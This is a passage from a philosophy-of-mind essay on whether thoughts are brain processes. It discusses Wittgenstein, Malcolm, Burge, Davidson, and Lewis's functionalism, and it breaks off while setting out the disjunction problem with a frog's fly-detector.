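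Molnar came close to conceding this point. He allowed that a headache can "represent" its cause in the sense in which smoke represents fire, but he added in a footnote that causes do not represent their effects. By that standard, solubility does not represent dissolving, even if dissolving is evidence of solubility. Molnar could accept this because he never claimed that solubility represents dissolving. It is more of a problem for Bauer, who needs a sense in which a cause can represent an effect that may never occur.

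But this difference in causal history does not separate minds from physical things. Martin and Pfeifer had argued that water can dissolve any lump of salt, whereas a person can think of one individual and not of another exactly like it. They attributed this to perception, which leaves the person with memory traces caused by that individual. Molnar replied by imagining a machine that examines a particular person's palm, stores traces of that encounter, and uses them to recognise the person later. Its disposition to respond to that palm is physical, and nobody supposes that the machine is conscious. Yet the machine has this disposition only because of its earlier contact with that palm. Molnar asked why, if such traces let the woman think of her own window, they would not also make the machine's state about its owner's palm.

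## The argument that a thought needs surroundings and a brain state does not

Suppose an engineer builds an exact copy of Molnar's machine, including the traces the original stored when it examined its owner's palm. The copy would respond to that palm just as the original does, but it would not be recognising the palm, because it had never encountered it. The same thing happens inside both machines, and only their pasts differ. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about expecting and hoping, and later philosophers developed it into an argument that a thought cannot be a brain process.

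### One minute of hoping

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein writes that an expectation is "imbedded in a situation, from which it arises". For example, a man may expect an explosion because the situation makes one likely. If he whispers "It'll go off now", his tone may show how he feels, but Wittgenstein denies that the words describe a feeling. Wittgenstein then asks whether anyone could feel ardent love or hope for one second, regardless of what came before or after it.

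Next he imagines sitting in his room, hoping that somebody will come and bring him money, and supposes that one minute of this could be cut out of its context. Any words he spoke in that minute would no longer belong to our language, and in different surroundings there might be no such thing as money. Wittgenstein compares this with the minute of a coronation in which a crown is placed on the head of the robed king. In different surroundings, gold could be the cheapest metal, the fabric of the robe could cost little to make, and a crown could be a parody of a respectable hat. The same movements could occur in both settings, but only in the first would they have the pomp and dignity of a coronation.

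Teichmann (2017), in *Not a Something*, reads such remarks as extending the logician Gottlob Frege's principle that we should ask for a word's meaning only in the context of a sentence. For example, the letters "rat" in "Socrates loved Plato" are not the word "rat". Similarly, pushing a bit of wood across a board is checkmate only within a game of chess. Teichmann applies the principle to thought with the example of a person who says, "When I said those words I was thinking of Margaret Thatcher." This person may have pictured her face, said her name or merely frowned. On Wittgenstein's view, none of these would be thinking of Thatcher unless the person had the right biography and the world contained her.

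Surroundings in this sense include more than causes. Wittgenstein says that he could not intend to play chess if the technique of the game did not exist, because an intention is embedded in human customs and institutions. He also had no causal theory of what expectations are about. Crane (2013) explains in *Wittgenstein and Intentionality* that Wittgenstein treated the connection between an expectation and its fulfilment as a matter of "grammar", his term for the rules by which we use words. On this view, we specify the expectation of rain as the one that rain would fulfil, and there is no deeper relation for a theory to discover. Someone who thinks that causes and effects give mental states their meaning can therefore agree with Wittgenstein that an isolated minute is not enough for hope, but needs a separate argument that the missing surroundings are causes and effects.

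### Malcolm's milk bottles

The identity theory is the view that mental events are brain processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* traces its modern form to Herbert Feigl and U. T. Place in the 1950s. Its defenders meant the kind of identity that science discovers, such as Place's example that a cloud is a mass of tiny particles in suspension. They did not claim that "thought" means the same as "brain process". J. J. C. Smart combined the identity theory with the view that physics can ultimately explain everything in the world, which his critics called scientific materialism.

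Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein at Cambridge, attacked this combination of views. In *Scientific Materialism and the Identity Theory* (1964), he considers the sudden thought that he has not put out the milk bottles. A person might express it by exclaiming, or by jumping up and carrying the bottles outside. But this behaviour expresses the thought only in certain circumstances, just as putting a crown on a man's head is a coronation only in certain circumstances. There has to be a practice of delivering milk and a rule that people leave empty bottles outside the door, and these require a community with a common language.

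Malcolm argued that if the thought is a brain process, then the brain process also needs these circumstances, and would not have occurred if nobody had ever delivered milk. He thought this was a problem for Smart because "a practice of delivering milk" is not a term of physics, so an explanation that mentioned everything the thought required could not be purely physical. In *Professor Malcolm on "Scientific Materialism and the Identity Theory"*, Sosa (1965) presents the argument as concluding that even a true identity theory would bring the materialist no closer to a single system of explanation in terms of physics.

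Malcolm's article also contains a separate argument about location, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* summarises. Brain processes happen at particular places in the body, but we attach no meaning to the claim that a thought about milk bottles is two inches behind someone's left eye. Jerome Shaffer had suggested adopting a rule that a thought is wherever its corresponding brain process is. Malcolm replied that statements made under this rule would only be shorthand for statements about where the brain process is. Hoffman (1967), in *Malcolm and Smart on Brain-Mind Identity*, took Malcolm to be arguing that the identity theory is unintelligible and so not even false. The argument from surroundings can't have that conclusion, because it relies on what would follow if the theory were true.

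The argument also has a limited range. Wittgenstein found it strange to speak of feeling deep grief for one second, but not of feeling violent pain for one second. Much of the early debate about the identity theory concerned sensations. In *Persons, Thoughts and Brains*, Clarke (1973) complained that identity theorists had made their task too easy by concentrating on the "lower" parts of the soul and neglecting the thoughts more typical of people.

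### From surroundings to non-identity

Malcolm inferred from the identity theory that the brain process would not have occurred without milk deliveries. An opponent of the theory can add that the process could have occurred without them, which gives the following argument:

1. This brain process could have occurred in quite different surroundings, such as a world where nobody had ever delivered milk.
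2. This thought could not have occurred in those surroundings.
3. If two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other.
4. Therefore, this thought is not this brain process.

Tyler Burge made much the same argument in 1979. He imagined a person whose body and behaviour stay the same while the surrounding community uses a word differently, so that the person has a different thought. He held that an occurrence of a thought could not have had a different content and still been the same event. But the physical event in the person's body need not change when the community's use of the word does, so it cannot be the thought.

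Malcolm's own examples make the claim about thoughts look too strong. Whoever organised the first milk round presumably thought about people putting their bottles out before anyone did. Someone who knows about milkmen only from an old novel can still wonder why a character hasn't put the bottles out. And if the dairy closed during the night, a man who wakes up worrying about his bottles has the same worry he would have had if it were still open. So the thought does not require milk deliveries at the time, or perhaps at any time. A defender could make the weaker claim that the thinker must have had some contact, direct or through other people, with things like bottles and doorsteps. This weaker claim is enough for the argument if a brain process of the same kind could occur in a creature with no such contact. An internalist would reply that such a creature would have the same thought.

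The claim about brain processes could be about types or tokens. Physiologists describe a process by the cells involved and how they fire, not by anything to do with milk, so a process of the same type could certainly occur elsewhere. It is less clear that this token, the process that took place in Malcolm's head, could have. Wittgenstein's thought experiment does not settle this, because we can imagine either transplanting a minute into new surroundings or making a copy of it there. If "this brain process" refers to the type and "this thought" to the token, the argument compares different things and proves nothing. If both phrases refer to types, it shows at most that a type of thought is not a type of brain process. It rules out that this one thought is this one brain process only if both phrases refer to tokens.

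### Identity and being made of something

Teichmann thinks Leibniz's Law, the principle that identical things share all their properties, is a poor guide to when we can redescribe one thing as another. A credit card can be redescribed as a piece of plastic, but someone who cancels a credit card does not cancel a piece of plastic. Similarly, Napoleon became emperor by putting a crown on his own head, but even if he put it on with both hands, he did not become emperor with both hands.

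Neither case shows that a thing can differ from itself. "With both hands" specifies how Napoleon performed an action, and whether it applies depends on how we describe that action. The sentence about Napoleon therefore resembles the one about Ava, who believes that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is. Leibniz's Law applies to what is true of a thing, not to every sentence that contains one of its names.

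The credit card is different because the plastic existed before the bank issued the card, which is a reason to say that the card is made of the plastic but not identical to it. If a thought is related to a brain process in the same way, the conclusion of the four-step argument is true but does little damage to physicalism. The thought would consist of a brain process in suitable surroundings, just as the card consists of a piece of plastic that a bank has issued.

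Teichmann goes further and doubts that a mental event has to consist of anything. In blindfold chess, where the players announce their moves, there is a white king but no piece of wood that it consists of. If a girl inherits a house by turning eighteen, it is hard to say what else happens that amounts to her inheriting it. A sudden thought might be like this, and then no particular brain process would be the thought. But the comparison is weaker for thoughts that have immediate effects. The thought about the bottles makes a man jump up and go to the kitchen, and it is natural to look for something in him that does this, whereas inheriting a house does not move the girl's limbs. Teichmann himself says that each *move* in blindfold chess consists of a player's saying certain words.

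### Davidson's sunburn

Donald Davidson accepted that what people think depends on their history and surroundings, as Putnam's Twin Earth story and his own Swampman story were meant to show. But he denied that this makes thoughts something other than states of the body. He uses the example of sunburn to argue for this in "Knowing One's Own Mind", a 1987 essay included in Davidson (2001), *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*.

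A sunburn has to be caused by the sun, but it can still be just a condition of the skin. If a lamp put another person's skin in an indistinguishable condition, that person would not be sunburned. Davidson thinks that a thought can likewise be a state of the body, even though we identify which thought it is partly by what caused it.

Andrew Woodfield argued that a state of mind about an external object cannot be a brain state, because no brain state presupposes that an external object exists. Davidson replies that this confuses things with their descriptions. States and events do not presuppose anything in themselves, though some descriptions of them do. Davidson's paternal grandfather did not presuppose Davidson, but describing a man as "Davidson's paternal grandfather" implies that Davidson exists. Likewise, "the thought that I have not put out the milk bottles" may pick out a process by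 its connections with bottles and other people, while a physiologist's description picks out the same process without mentioning them.

The comparison shows that a state can be entirely inside a person even if its usual name implies something about the world outside, but it does not show that thoughts are brain processes. We can find a burn by examining someone's skin and then ask what caused it, but we do not yet have a similar way to find the thought about the milk bottles in someone's brain. An identity theorist therefore needs another reason to believe that some process in the brain fits both the mental and the physical description. Davidson says he has argued elsewhere that there is such a process.

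He also considers an objection about self-knowledge. A doctor who can examine only the skin cannot tell whether it is sunburned, only that it has what Davidson calls "sunnishburn", a condition just like sunburn except that the sun may or may not have caused it. If people learn what they are thinking by looking inward, they seem to be in the doctor's position, and cannot tell whether they are thinking about milk or about something that resembles it. Ludwig raised a similar worry about Putnam's cases.

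Davidson answers that people do not learn what they think by inspecting objects in their minds. In the most basic cases, a person's words and thoughts are about whatever regularly causes that person to apply those words. The same history that makes someone's thought be about milk therefore makes the word "milk" mean milk when they report the thought. So a person can be wrong about what is in a particular glass, but cannot be misapplying the word in general. This explains why people's reports of their own thoughts are usually correct. It doesn't follow that people could notice if they moved, without knowing it, to a place where their words gradually came to mean something else.

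### Two senses of "could not"

"A sunburn could not have come from a lamp" can mean two things. Read as a claim about the description, which philosophers call *de dicto*, it means that nothing counts as a sunburn unless the sun caused it, which is true by definition. Read as a claim about the thing, which they call *de re*, it means that a particular burn, such as one a man got at the beach, could not have come from a lamp. The definition of "sunburn" does not settle this second claim. If the man had stayed indoors under a lamp, he might have had a burn of the same depth in the same place, and it is a further question whether it would have been the same burn.

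The same ambiguity affects the claim that the thought about the milk bottles could not have occurred in certain surroundings. It may mean that nothing there would count as that thought. But the brain process would not have counted as that thought there either, so we have not found a difference between them. The conclusion follows only if this very event could not have happened there under any description. Wittgenstein's coronation example does not support that stronger claim, because the same act of placing a crown on a head might have been part of a rehearsal.

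Malcolm saw part of this problem. In a footnote he warns that "it is easy to commit a fallacy here." The circumstances he describes are conceptually necessary for his thought, but even if the thought were a brain process, they might not be conceptually necessary for that process. He is right, because the concept of a firing nerve cell includes nothing about milk. But he adds that the brain process would still need the circumstances in the sense that it would not have occurred without them.

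This does not follow either. A sunburn is by definition caused by the sun, and the burn on the man's shoulder is a sunburn, but he could have got that same burn from a lamp. Malcolm's inference works only if the event that is the thought about the milk bottles could not have occurred without being that thought. The identity theorist may still agree that the man's brain process would not in fact have occurred without milk deliveries, since if his lifelong habits had been different, a different process would probably have been going on in his brain that morning. This is an ordinary fact about causes and does not threaten the identity theory.

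Burge makes a stronger claim about the mental event itself. He finds it very implausible that the same event could have had a different content, and he suggests that materialism has "schooled the imagination" to think otherwise. Davidson accepts this premise and even calls its denial absurd. If two mental events have different contents, he says, they are surely different events. He replies that Burge's examples show only that two people can be physically similar while thinking different things, and that their brain events are still two events with different causal histories. To rule out every identity theory, Burge would have to rely much more heavily on assumptions about which properties a thing could not lack.

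This answers arguments that compare two people, but Burge's argument compares a person's actual situation with one that the same person might have been in. Knowing that two events with different contents are distinct does not tell us whether a single event might have had a different content. An identity theorist can respond to Burge in two ways.

One response to the argument is to accept that the brain event could not have had a different content, and to conclude that it could not have had a very different history. Any process in a world without the relevant surroundings would then be a different process, however similar. This is consistent, but nothing in physiology supports it. The other response is to say that the same event could have had a different content, or none. We should expect this if being about milk bottles is like being a widow, though Burge would find it implausible. Xanthippe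 was a widow, but the same woman might have died before Socrates and never been one. The second response therefore fits better with the view that a mental state has its meaning through its relations to other things.

### Whether the physical has to be local

The claim that a physical condition is the same whatever surrounds it is plausible only for a thing's intrinsic physical properties, which we might call local, such as a salt crystal's cubic shape. In a broader sense, a thing's physical properties also include its relations to other physical things and its history, such as the fact that a burn was caused by the sun.

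Milk bottles, doorsteps and vans are physical, and so are the sounds from which a child learns the word "milk". If two people have exactly similar brains but only one of them has lived among such things, their causal histories differ, so there is, as Davidson notes, something different about them "even in the physical world". Wittgenstein and Malcolm give no example in which thoughts differ but everything physical is the same, past and present, near and far. Their cases are therefore compatible with physicalism, as long as physicalism doesn't require everything mental to depend only on what is inside the skull.

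Thomas Nagel's version of physicalism can accommodate this. Nagel, who wrote in 1965 that physicalism "repels me although I am persuaded of its truth" (quoted in Tümkaya 2021), proposed to identify a person's having a sensation with the person's body being in a certain physical state, rather than the sensation itself with a brain process. If we extend this to thoughts, we no longer have to say where in the head a thought is. The body's state can also depend on things outside the body, as being sunburned or in orbit does.

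Malcolm could object that this misses his point about explanation. The vans and bottles may be physical, but physics has no term for the rule that people leave their empty bottles outside. Sosa replied to this part of Malcolm's case and cited Israel Scheffler's discussion of what philosophers now usually call the intensionality of explanation, meaning that whether one thing explains another can depend on how we describe them. Physics might explain why a bit of wood moved two squares across a board without explaining why the move was checkmate, even though the movement of the wood was the checkmate. Similarly, physics might explain the process in Malcolm's brain without explaining it as a thought about milk bottles. Sosa said he was not trying to answer Malcolm's other objections to materialism.

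It is therefore possible to accept Smart's view that mental events are physical events without accepting his view that physics can explain everything. Davidson accepts the first view but thinks that concepts such as belief and desire cannot be fitted into a system of laws like that of physics. Malcolm's milk bottles example is a much better objection to Smart's view that physics can explain everything than to his view that thoughts are brain processes.

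### Why a brain pattern is not enough

A weaker claim survives these objections. However precisely we specify a pattern of brain activity, something could have that pattern without having a thought with a given content, such as that the milk bottles are still indoors. Likewise, skin could be in exactly the same condition as sunburnt skin without being sunburnt. Because this is a claim about types, it does not depend on whether a particular brain event could have had a different history. It also allows every token thought to be a token brain process. Davidson says that, with some further assumptions, the dependence of thoughts on external things counts against identifying types of mental state with types of physical state, but if anything supports the identity of tokens.

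Another argument against type identity is that people can have the same mental state while quite different physical things happen in them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malcolm later argued along these lines that countless things can count as wanting to catch a bus, from looking up the time and calmly finishing breakfast to running out of the house in a panic. If he is right, no single pattern is *necessary* for that want. The argument from surroundings instead concerns whether any pattern is *sufficient*.

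The weaker claim still assumes that an exactly similar brain in very different surroundings might not have the same thought, which internalists deny. The assumption is most convincing for thoughts about institutions such as money, chess and milk rounds. It is less obvious for a wish that a pain would stop, which someone might have without belonging to any community. Even where the assumption holds, Wittgenstein's and Malcolm's examples don't show which surroundings matter. They involve present customs, past events and a shared language, whereas David Lewis and David Armstrong explained what makes a state mental by its typical causes and effects.

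## Typical causes and effects as what makes a state mental

Lewis and Armstrong's account began with a problem about how to describe experiences. In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart observed that science seemed to find nothing in the world but increasingly complex arrangements of physical parts, except for consciousness. He held that sensations are brain processes. Saying that they are only correlated with brain processes would still treat the two as separate things, as footprints are separate from the burglars we correlate them with. But when someone has an orange after-image, nothing in the brain is orange, so Smart had to explain what the person is reporting.

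Smart answered that the person means roughly "something is going on in me that is like what goes on when I am awake, my eyes are open, and there is an orange in front of me in good light." The report picks out the experience by the circumstances in which it usually happens. Smart called such reports "topic-neutral" because they leave open whether what is going on is physical.

David Chalmers objected that "something is going on" covers too much. A person's heart beats both while they look at an orange and while they have an after-image, so the description seems to fit the heartbeat too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart would reply by stressing the word "typically". The heart also beats when there is no orange, so its beating is not typical of seeing one. "Typical" here has to mean something like "distinctive", because in the everyday sense a beating heart is typical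 of people who look at oranges. David Lewis made the analysis stricter by requiring typical causes or effects rather than mere accompaniments. This excludes the heartbeat because an orange in good light causes only the experience.

### Lewis's bicycle lock

In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, Lewis (1966) compared experiences to the state of a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that setting the combination typically causes, and that typically causes the lock to open when someone pulls it gently. We can know this without knowing anything about the lock's insides. If we take the lock apart, we may find that setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs, and that the lock opens at a gentle pull when the slots are in line. It follows from what "unlocked" means and how the discs work that, for this lock, being unlocked is having its slots in line.

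The argument about experiences has the same form:

1. What makes an experience the experience it is, such as a pain, is its causal role, meaning its most typical causes and effects. For instance, injury typically causes pain, and pain typically causes wincing.
2. Physical events never need a non-physical explanation. Wincing is a physical event, so nothing non-physical causes it.
3. Whatever has the causal role of pain must therefore be physical, and the only plausible candidates are states of the nervous system.

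The first premise does not assume materialism. Lewis pointed out that someone who thought experiences were pulsations of ectoplasm could accept it. The premise does exclude the view that experiences have no physical effects. A defender of that view might say that non-physical experiences accompany brain states so regularly that the experiences share the brain states' effects. Lewis answered that a "power on" light may be lit whenever a motor runs, but the current, not the light, drives the motor.

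Lewis argued, without claiming to prove the first premise, that it keeps what is right in behaviourism and avoids its difficulties with unusual cases. Behaviourism holds that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, so it cannot allow for a perfect actor who behaves for life as if in pain without feeling any, or a totally paralysed person who feels pain and never shows it. But if pain is an inner state that only *typically* causes wincing, it can occur in someone who never winces, and something else can cause the actor's wincing.

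The lock's unlocked state has typical causes and effects, but it is neither mental nor about anything. Having a causal role is therefore not enough, so a defender of the account has to say which roles make a state mental.

### Armstrong and Dennett

David Armstrong defined a mental state as a state of the person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". He added that some mental states are also apt to be brought about by certain stimuli. "Apt" allows for exceptions, much as "typically" does. The woman's belief that her kitchen window is open is apt to send her home to shut it, even if she stays on the bus. *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020) describes how, on this view, we first understand mental states through what they cause, and science then finds out which brain states have those effects.

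Armstrong and Lewis wanted to know which physical state a given mental state is. In his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett asked what gives an event in the brain its content. He proposed that the event has content only through its links to the stimulation that normally causes it and the behaviour it normally leads to, and that this behaviour must suit the creature's needs. Suppose the same burst of nerve impulses occurs in two animals. In one, a shadow passing over the eye triggers it and the animal flees. In the other, an empty stomach triggers it and the animal eats. A physiologist who recorded only the bursts would find no difference between them, and on Dennett's view neither burst alone would mean danger or food.

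### A Ramsey sentence about thirst

An account of thirst has to mention wanting to drink, but wanting is a mental state too, so the account seems to explain one mental state by another. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) avoids this circularity with a technique from Frank Ramsey. Lewis's example is a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but they learn from the story that X, Y and Z are whoever did these things. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did them, and no other three people did, then X is Plum.

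Lewis suggested treating common-sense psychology as a story of the same kind. Here is a very short one about thirst:

1. Going without water typically causes thirst.
2. Thirst typically causes a desire to drink.
3. A desire to drink typically causes someone who has a glass of water to drink it.

To get the Ramsey sentence, we replace each mental term with a variable and say that something fits the result. There is a state *x* and a state *y* such that going without water typically causes *x*, *x* typically causes *y*, and *y* typically causes someone who has a glass of water to drink it. If C(*a*, *b*) means that *a* typically causes *b*, *w* is going without water, and *d* is drinking the water one has, the sentence is

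∃*x* ∃*y* [C(*w*, *x*) & C(*x*, *y*) & C(*y*, *d*)].

No mental terms remain. We can now define thirst as the first member of the one pair of states that fits this pattern, and the desire to drink as the second. If physiologists discover that the pair consists of two brain states, thirst is the first of those brain states.

But three platitudes are too few. Going without water makes the blood more concentrated, and concentrated blood leads to a desire to drink, so it fits the place of *x* as well as any brain state does. Lewis thinks that when more than one set of things fits a story, the names in it name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. So we need to add something that is true of thirst but not of concentrated blood, such as that thirst typically fades soon after a long drink. The blood takes longer to return to normal.

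The third platitude also fails for someone who thinks the glass contains bleach. To repair it, we have to add that the person believes the glass contains water, and this belief needs its own variable and platitudes. The full story would include every platitude about the mind that is common knowledge, though Lewis required only that most of them be true.

Lewis did not believe that anyone ever invented psychology in this way. He called the idea a myth, but possibly a good one, in the sense that mental words may mean just what they would mean if it were true. His only evidence for this was that the myth would explain why behaviourism had seemed plausible to many philosophers.

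Functionalists usually read the resulting definition as saying that being in pain is having *some state or other* with the causal role of pain, whereas Lewis said that pain is *the state that has the role*. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis wrote that he did not know whether he was a functionalist, because people disagree about what the word means. The choice between the two readings matters for whether mental states cause anything. In *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, Crane (1992) discusses the objection that a mousetrap's wood and spring kill the mouse, and that its being a mousetrap causes nothing further. If pain is merely having some state with a certain role, it too may seem to cause nothing. For Lewis, pain is the brain state itself, which does make people wince.

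On Lewis's reading, the brain state has its role only because of the laws of nature and the way the body works, and the same state could have lacked that role. Being pain is like being a widow in this respect, as the argument requires.

### Madmen and Martians

Lewis tested his account in a 1980 essay, "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", with two imaginary characters, a Martian and a madman. Philosophers conventionally suppose that in humans the firing of certain nerve cells, called C-fibres, plays the role of pain. The Martian has no C-fibres. When something injures him, cavities in his feet inflate, and this makes him groan and try to escape. The madman is human and his C-fibres fire, but with strange causes and effects. Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen* quotes the case, in which moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes the madman's pain, and the pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him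 cross his legs and snap his fingers. He does not want to be rid of the pain.

Lewis thought that both the madman and the Martian could be in pain. He therefore could not define pain as the firing of C-fibres in every creature, which would exclude the Martian, or require that the state have its usual causes and effects in the sufferer, which would exclude the madman. Instead, he defined pain relative to a population. A state is pain *for a population* if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects of pain whenever a member is in it. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because his C-fibres are firing, and in most humans that state has the causes and effects of pain.

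Everything then depends on which population is appropriate. Lewis gave four considerations, which Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, lists:

1. The population is humankind.
2. The individual belongs to it.
3. The individual is not exceptional in it.
4. It is a natural kind, such as a species.

Lewis said that a mad Martian would be in pain when his feet inflated, because the second and fourth considerations together favour the Martians. Alward replies that simply counting considerations produces a three-way tie, because humankind satisfies the first and fourth, the Martians the second and fourth, and the mad Martians the second and third.

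Giving the considerations different weights does not obviously help. Suppose that humans belong to a larger biological group in which the firing of C-fibres usually has the causes and effects it has in the madman. To compare him with humans rather than with that group, the first consideration has to outweigh the third. But an intelligent robot should be compared with other robots of its design, which are not a natural kind, rather than with humans, and that requires the third to outweigh the first. Alward concludes that Lewis's view may be beyond repair. His cases at least show that "typical" does not pick out a population by itself.

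Another worry is that the account makes a person's mental states depend on other people. Joseph Owens, whom Elliott discusses, imagined a woman called Mary whose body stays the same while the community around her varies. In some communities her physical state plays the role of pain, and in others a different state does. So it seems Mary would be in pain in some communities but not in others, even though nothing in her has changed. Elliott answers that the relevant population includes people as they would have been in similar circumstances. The make-up of the actual community then matters much less, although Mary's pain still depends on what is typical of creatures like her.

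Many people will find this hard to believe about a feeling. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) insists that his theory does not leave feeling out, because being in pain and feeling pain are the same thing. A theory of which state is pain is therefore also a theory of how that state feels. He accepts that someone who has never tasted Vegemite does not know what it is like, but he thinks they lack only an ability to recognise and imagine the taste, not a piece of information. This answer will not persuade anyone who is convinced that a person's feelings depend only on what is inside that person.

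The argument about meaning does not depend on pain working this way. Lewis also applied the idea to beliefs, using the example of Karl, who believes he is a fool. Karl's behaviour might give us no reason to attribute that belief to him, but he could still have it because he is in a state that plays that belief's role in most people. It is easier to accept that other people help determine what someone believes than that they help determine whether he is in pain.

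### Sorting tokens into types

The woman on the bus saw that her kitchen window was open, and she gets off at the next stop. Her brother in another city also believes it is open, because she rang to tell him, but he only mentions it to his wife. These two beliefs share hardly any causes or effects, so what makes them tokens of the same belief?

Looking at what each person would do in other circumstances does not remove the difficulty. The brother would not go to the window even if he were on the bus, because he does not have a key. Their beliefs would have the same effects only if their other beliefs and desires were the same, which is never true of two people. The madman raises the same difficulty, since his pain would have strange effects in any circumstances.

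Lewis assigned the causal role to types of state, so he did not have to compare tokens one by one. A token only has to belong to the type. But we can't find out what is typical of a type until we know which tokens belong to it. If we sort tokens by the role each one plays, we exclude the madman's pain, which doesn't play the typical role. The alternative is to sort them by physical likeness, but Elliott argues that even then there are too many ways to group them.

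He imagines six mice with five neurons each. Each neuron is type *a* or type *b*, and each mouse has a different proportion of the two. The three mice with mostly *a* neurons behave one way, and the three with mostly *b* neurons behave another, so there obviously seem to be two mental states, with three mice in each. But if a group may contain one exception, we can swap a mouse from the first group with one from the second, and each group will still typically behave as before. Since we can do this with any mouse, there is no fact about which mental state a particular mouse is in.

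Swapping one person for another would make even less difference to what is typical of humans. Elliott concludes that Lewis's theory, as stated, would allow us to interpret anyone as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires.

He regards this as a reason to refine the theory, not to reject it, and considers two repairs. We could prefer the grouping with the fewest exceptions, but then we could always redefine pain to exclude the madman. We could instead prefer natural groupings, such as "having mostly *a* neurons". This works well for the mice, but human brains vary and can reorganise after injury, so that a region that normally serves one sense comes to serve another. It would be surprising if the brains of the woman and her brother shared some simple physical feature whenever they both believed that the window was open. Elliott also briefly suggests that a state might have the *function*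 of playing a certain role, which is different from usually playing it. Teleosemantics builds on a similar idea.

### Roles that change together

If the role of thirst involves desires, and the role of a desire involves beliefs, a change in one role might change all the others. Lewis described an extreme case. Suppose common-sense psychology includes the platitude that people believe they are in pain only when they are, and suppose no state counts as pain or as this belief if the platitude is false. Now suppose someone is in the state that is usually this belief but not in the state that is usually pain. The platitude would be false of this person, who would then have no mental states at all. Lewis neither accepted nor rejected the assumptions behind this case.

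In a more ordinary case, the woman learns that the window's hinge has broken. Her belief that the window is open would previously have led her to shut it herself, but now it leads her to ring a joiner. If every causal link helps to determine which belief it is, she no longer has the belief she had this morning, and no two people ever share a belief.

Lewis can resist this conclusion, because his definition uses only platitudes that are common knowledge, and the broken hinge is not among them. He also treated belief as a single relation between people and propositions, rather than a separate state for each proposition. The platitudes about belief are general. One is that someone who wants something and believes that a certain action will bring it about typically performs that action. This was true of the woman before and after she learned about the hinge. The reply explains how a state can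 remain a belief while its particular effects change. But these platitudes do not mention windows, and we can apply them to her only once we know which proposition she believes.

### Where a causal role stops

Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief, which Crane quotes, helps connect a state with a proposition. Someone who believes that P, on this definition, is disposed to act in ways that would generally get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. The woman's belief leads her to shut the window if she wants to keep burglars out, and to leave it alone if she wants fresh air. This suggests an answer to Grice's objection about tail coats, which people typically put on when they think they are going to a dance. Putting on a tail coat has typical causes and effects, but it does not guide the wearer's other actions in ways that would generally get them what they want if there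 were a dance.

Behaviour alone still does not settle what a person believes or wants. When the woman pushes the window frame, we can say that she believes the window is open and wants it shut. We could also say that she believes it is shut, wants it open, and thinks that pushing the frame opens it. Both explanations predict the push. Lewis proposed to exclude some strange interpretations by limiting beliefs and desires to fairly natural contents, but "the window is shut" is as natural as "the window is open". The causes of her belief are more helpful, because open windows typically cause people to believe that windows are open.

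Typical causes and effects can explain what a mental state is about only if the causes include things outside the body, such as an open window. In 1972 Lewis defined mental states by their relations to "sensory stimuli, motor responses, and other mental states", which could refer to light striking the eye and muscles contracting. But in the same article he suggested defining a sensation of red by the presence of something red in front of the person's eyes, which is a condition of the surroundings. Whether the surroundings count matters a great deal for a belief about a distant window, but hardly at all for pain, because the injury that typically causes pain is in the body.

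In the 1980s Gilbert Harman and Ned Block drew attention to the choice between short roles, which stop at the surface of the body, and long roles, which also include things in the world. Harman argued that the roles that give thoughts their content are long. Block thought a short role was one part of meaning and a second part connected the thought with the world. The platitudes about thirst describe a long role, because they mention water. To make it short, we would have to replace "going without water" with signals from the body and "drinking it" with movements of the hand and throat. A liquid that was not water could then fit the same role if it affected the body as water does, as in Putnam's Twin Earth story.

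A short role may therefore be enough to make the woman's state a belief rather than a hope or a fear, because these states interact differently with other states and with movement. It may also determine which conclusions she draws from the belief. But it does not determine that the belief is about *her* window, since a window just like it in another kitchen could send the same pattern of light to her eyes.

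Long roles face a difficulty about causation. Crane asks how the fact that a thought represents Chicago could affect what he does in London. He considers this a real problem, unlike several other objections to mental causation. Similarly, impulses in the woman's nerves move her arm, and would move it in the same way whichever window she had seen. A defender of long roles can reply that the window helps determine which belief she has without adding to what moves her arm, just as the sun makes a burn a sunburn without making it hurt more than an identical burn from a lamp.

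Long roles also contain too much. The builder who fitted the window, the window itself, the light it reflects and the activity in her optic nerve are all typical causes of her belief, but the belief is about only one of them. Sometimes a belief is not even about its most common causes. At night, cats and water pipes probably cause more beliefs about burglars than burglars do. Elliott points out that "typically, As are Bs" does not imply "typically, Bs are As". So a burglar in plain view may typically cause a belief in a burglar, even if such beliefs do not typically come from burglars. But a cat that looks exactly like a burglar in bad light also typically causes that belief, so we still need a reason to say that the belief is about burglars and not about burglars or cats in bad light.

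## How causal links settle what a state is about

Philosophers have studied mistakes like taking a cat for a burglar in a much simpler animal, the frog. Frogs flick out their tongues at flies, but also at many other small moving things, including lead pellets. Suppose a detector in one frog's visual system fires 100 times in a day, and each firing makes the frog flick out its tongue. Flies cause 90 of the firings, and an experimenter's pellets cause the other 10.

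If causes determine what a firing is about, we need to explain why it is about flies and not pellets. The explanation can't assume that the firing already means "fly", even though it seems natural to say that it does and that the frog makes ten mistakes.

### The disjunction problem

By Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain. Suppose that the content of a firing is the information it carries. It then follows in a few steps that the detector is never wrong:

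1. Of the 100 firings, 90 come from flies, so P(fly | firing) = 0.9. A firing does not guarantee a fly, so it does not mean "fly".
2. P(pellet | firing) = 0.1, so a firing does not mean "pellet" either.
3. P(fly or pellet | firing) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. A firing does guarantee that there is a fly or a pellet, so it means "fly or pellet".
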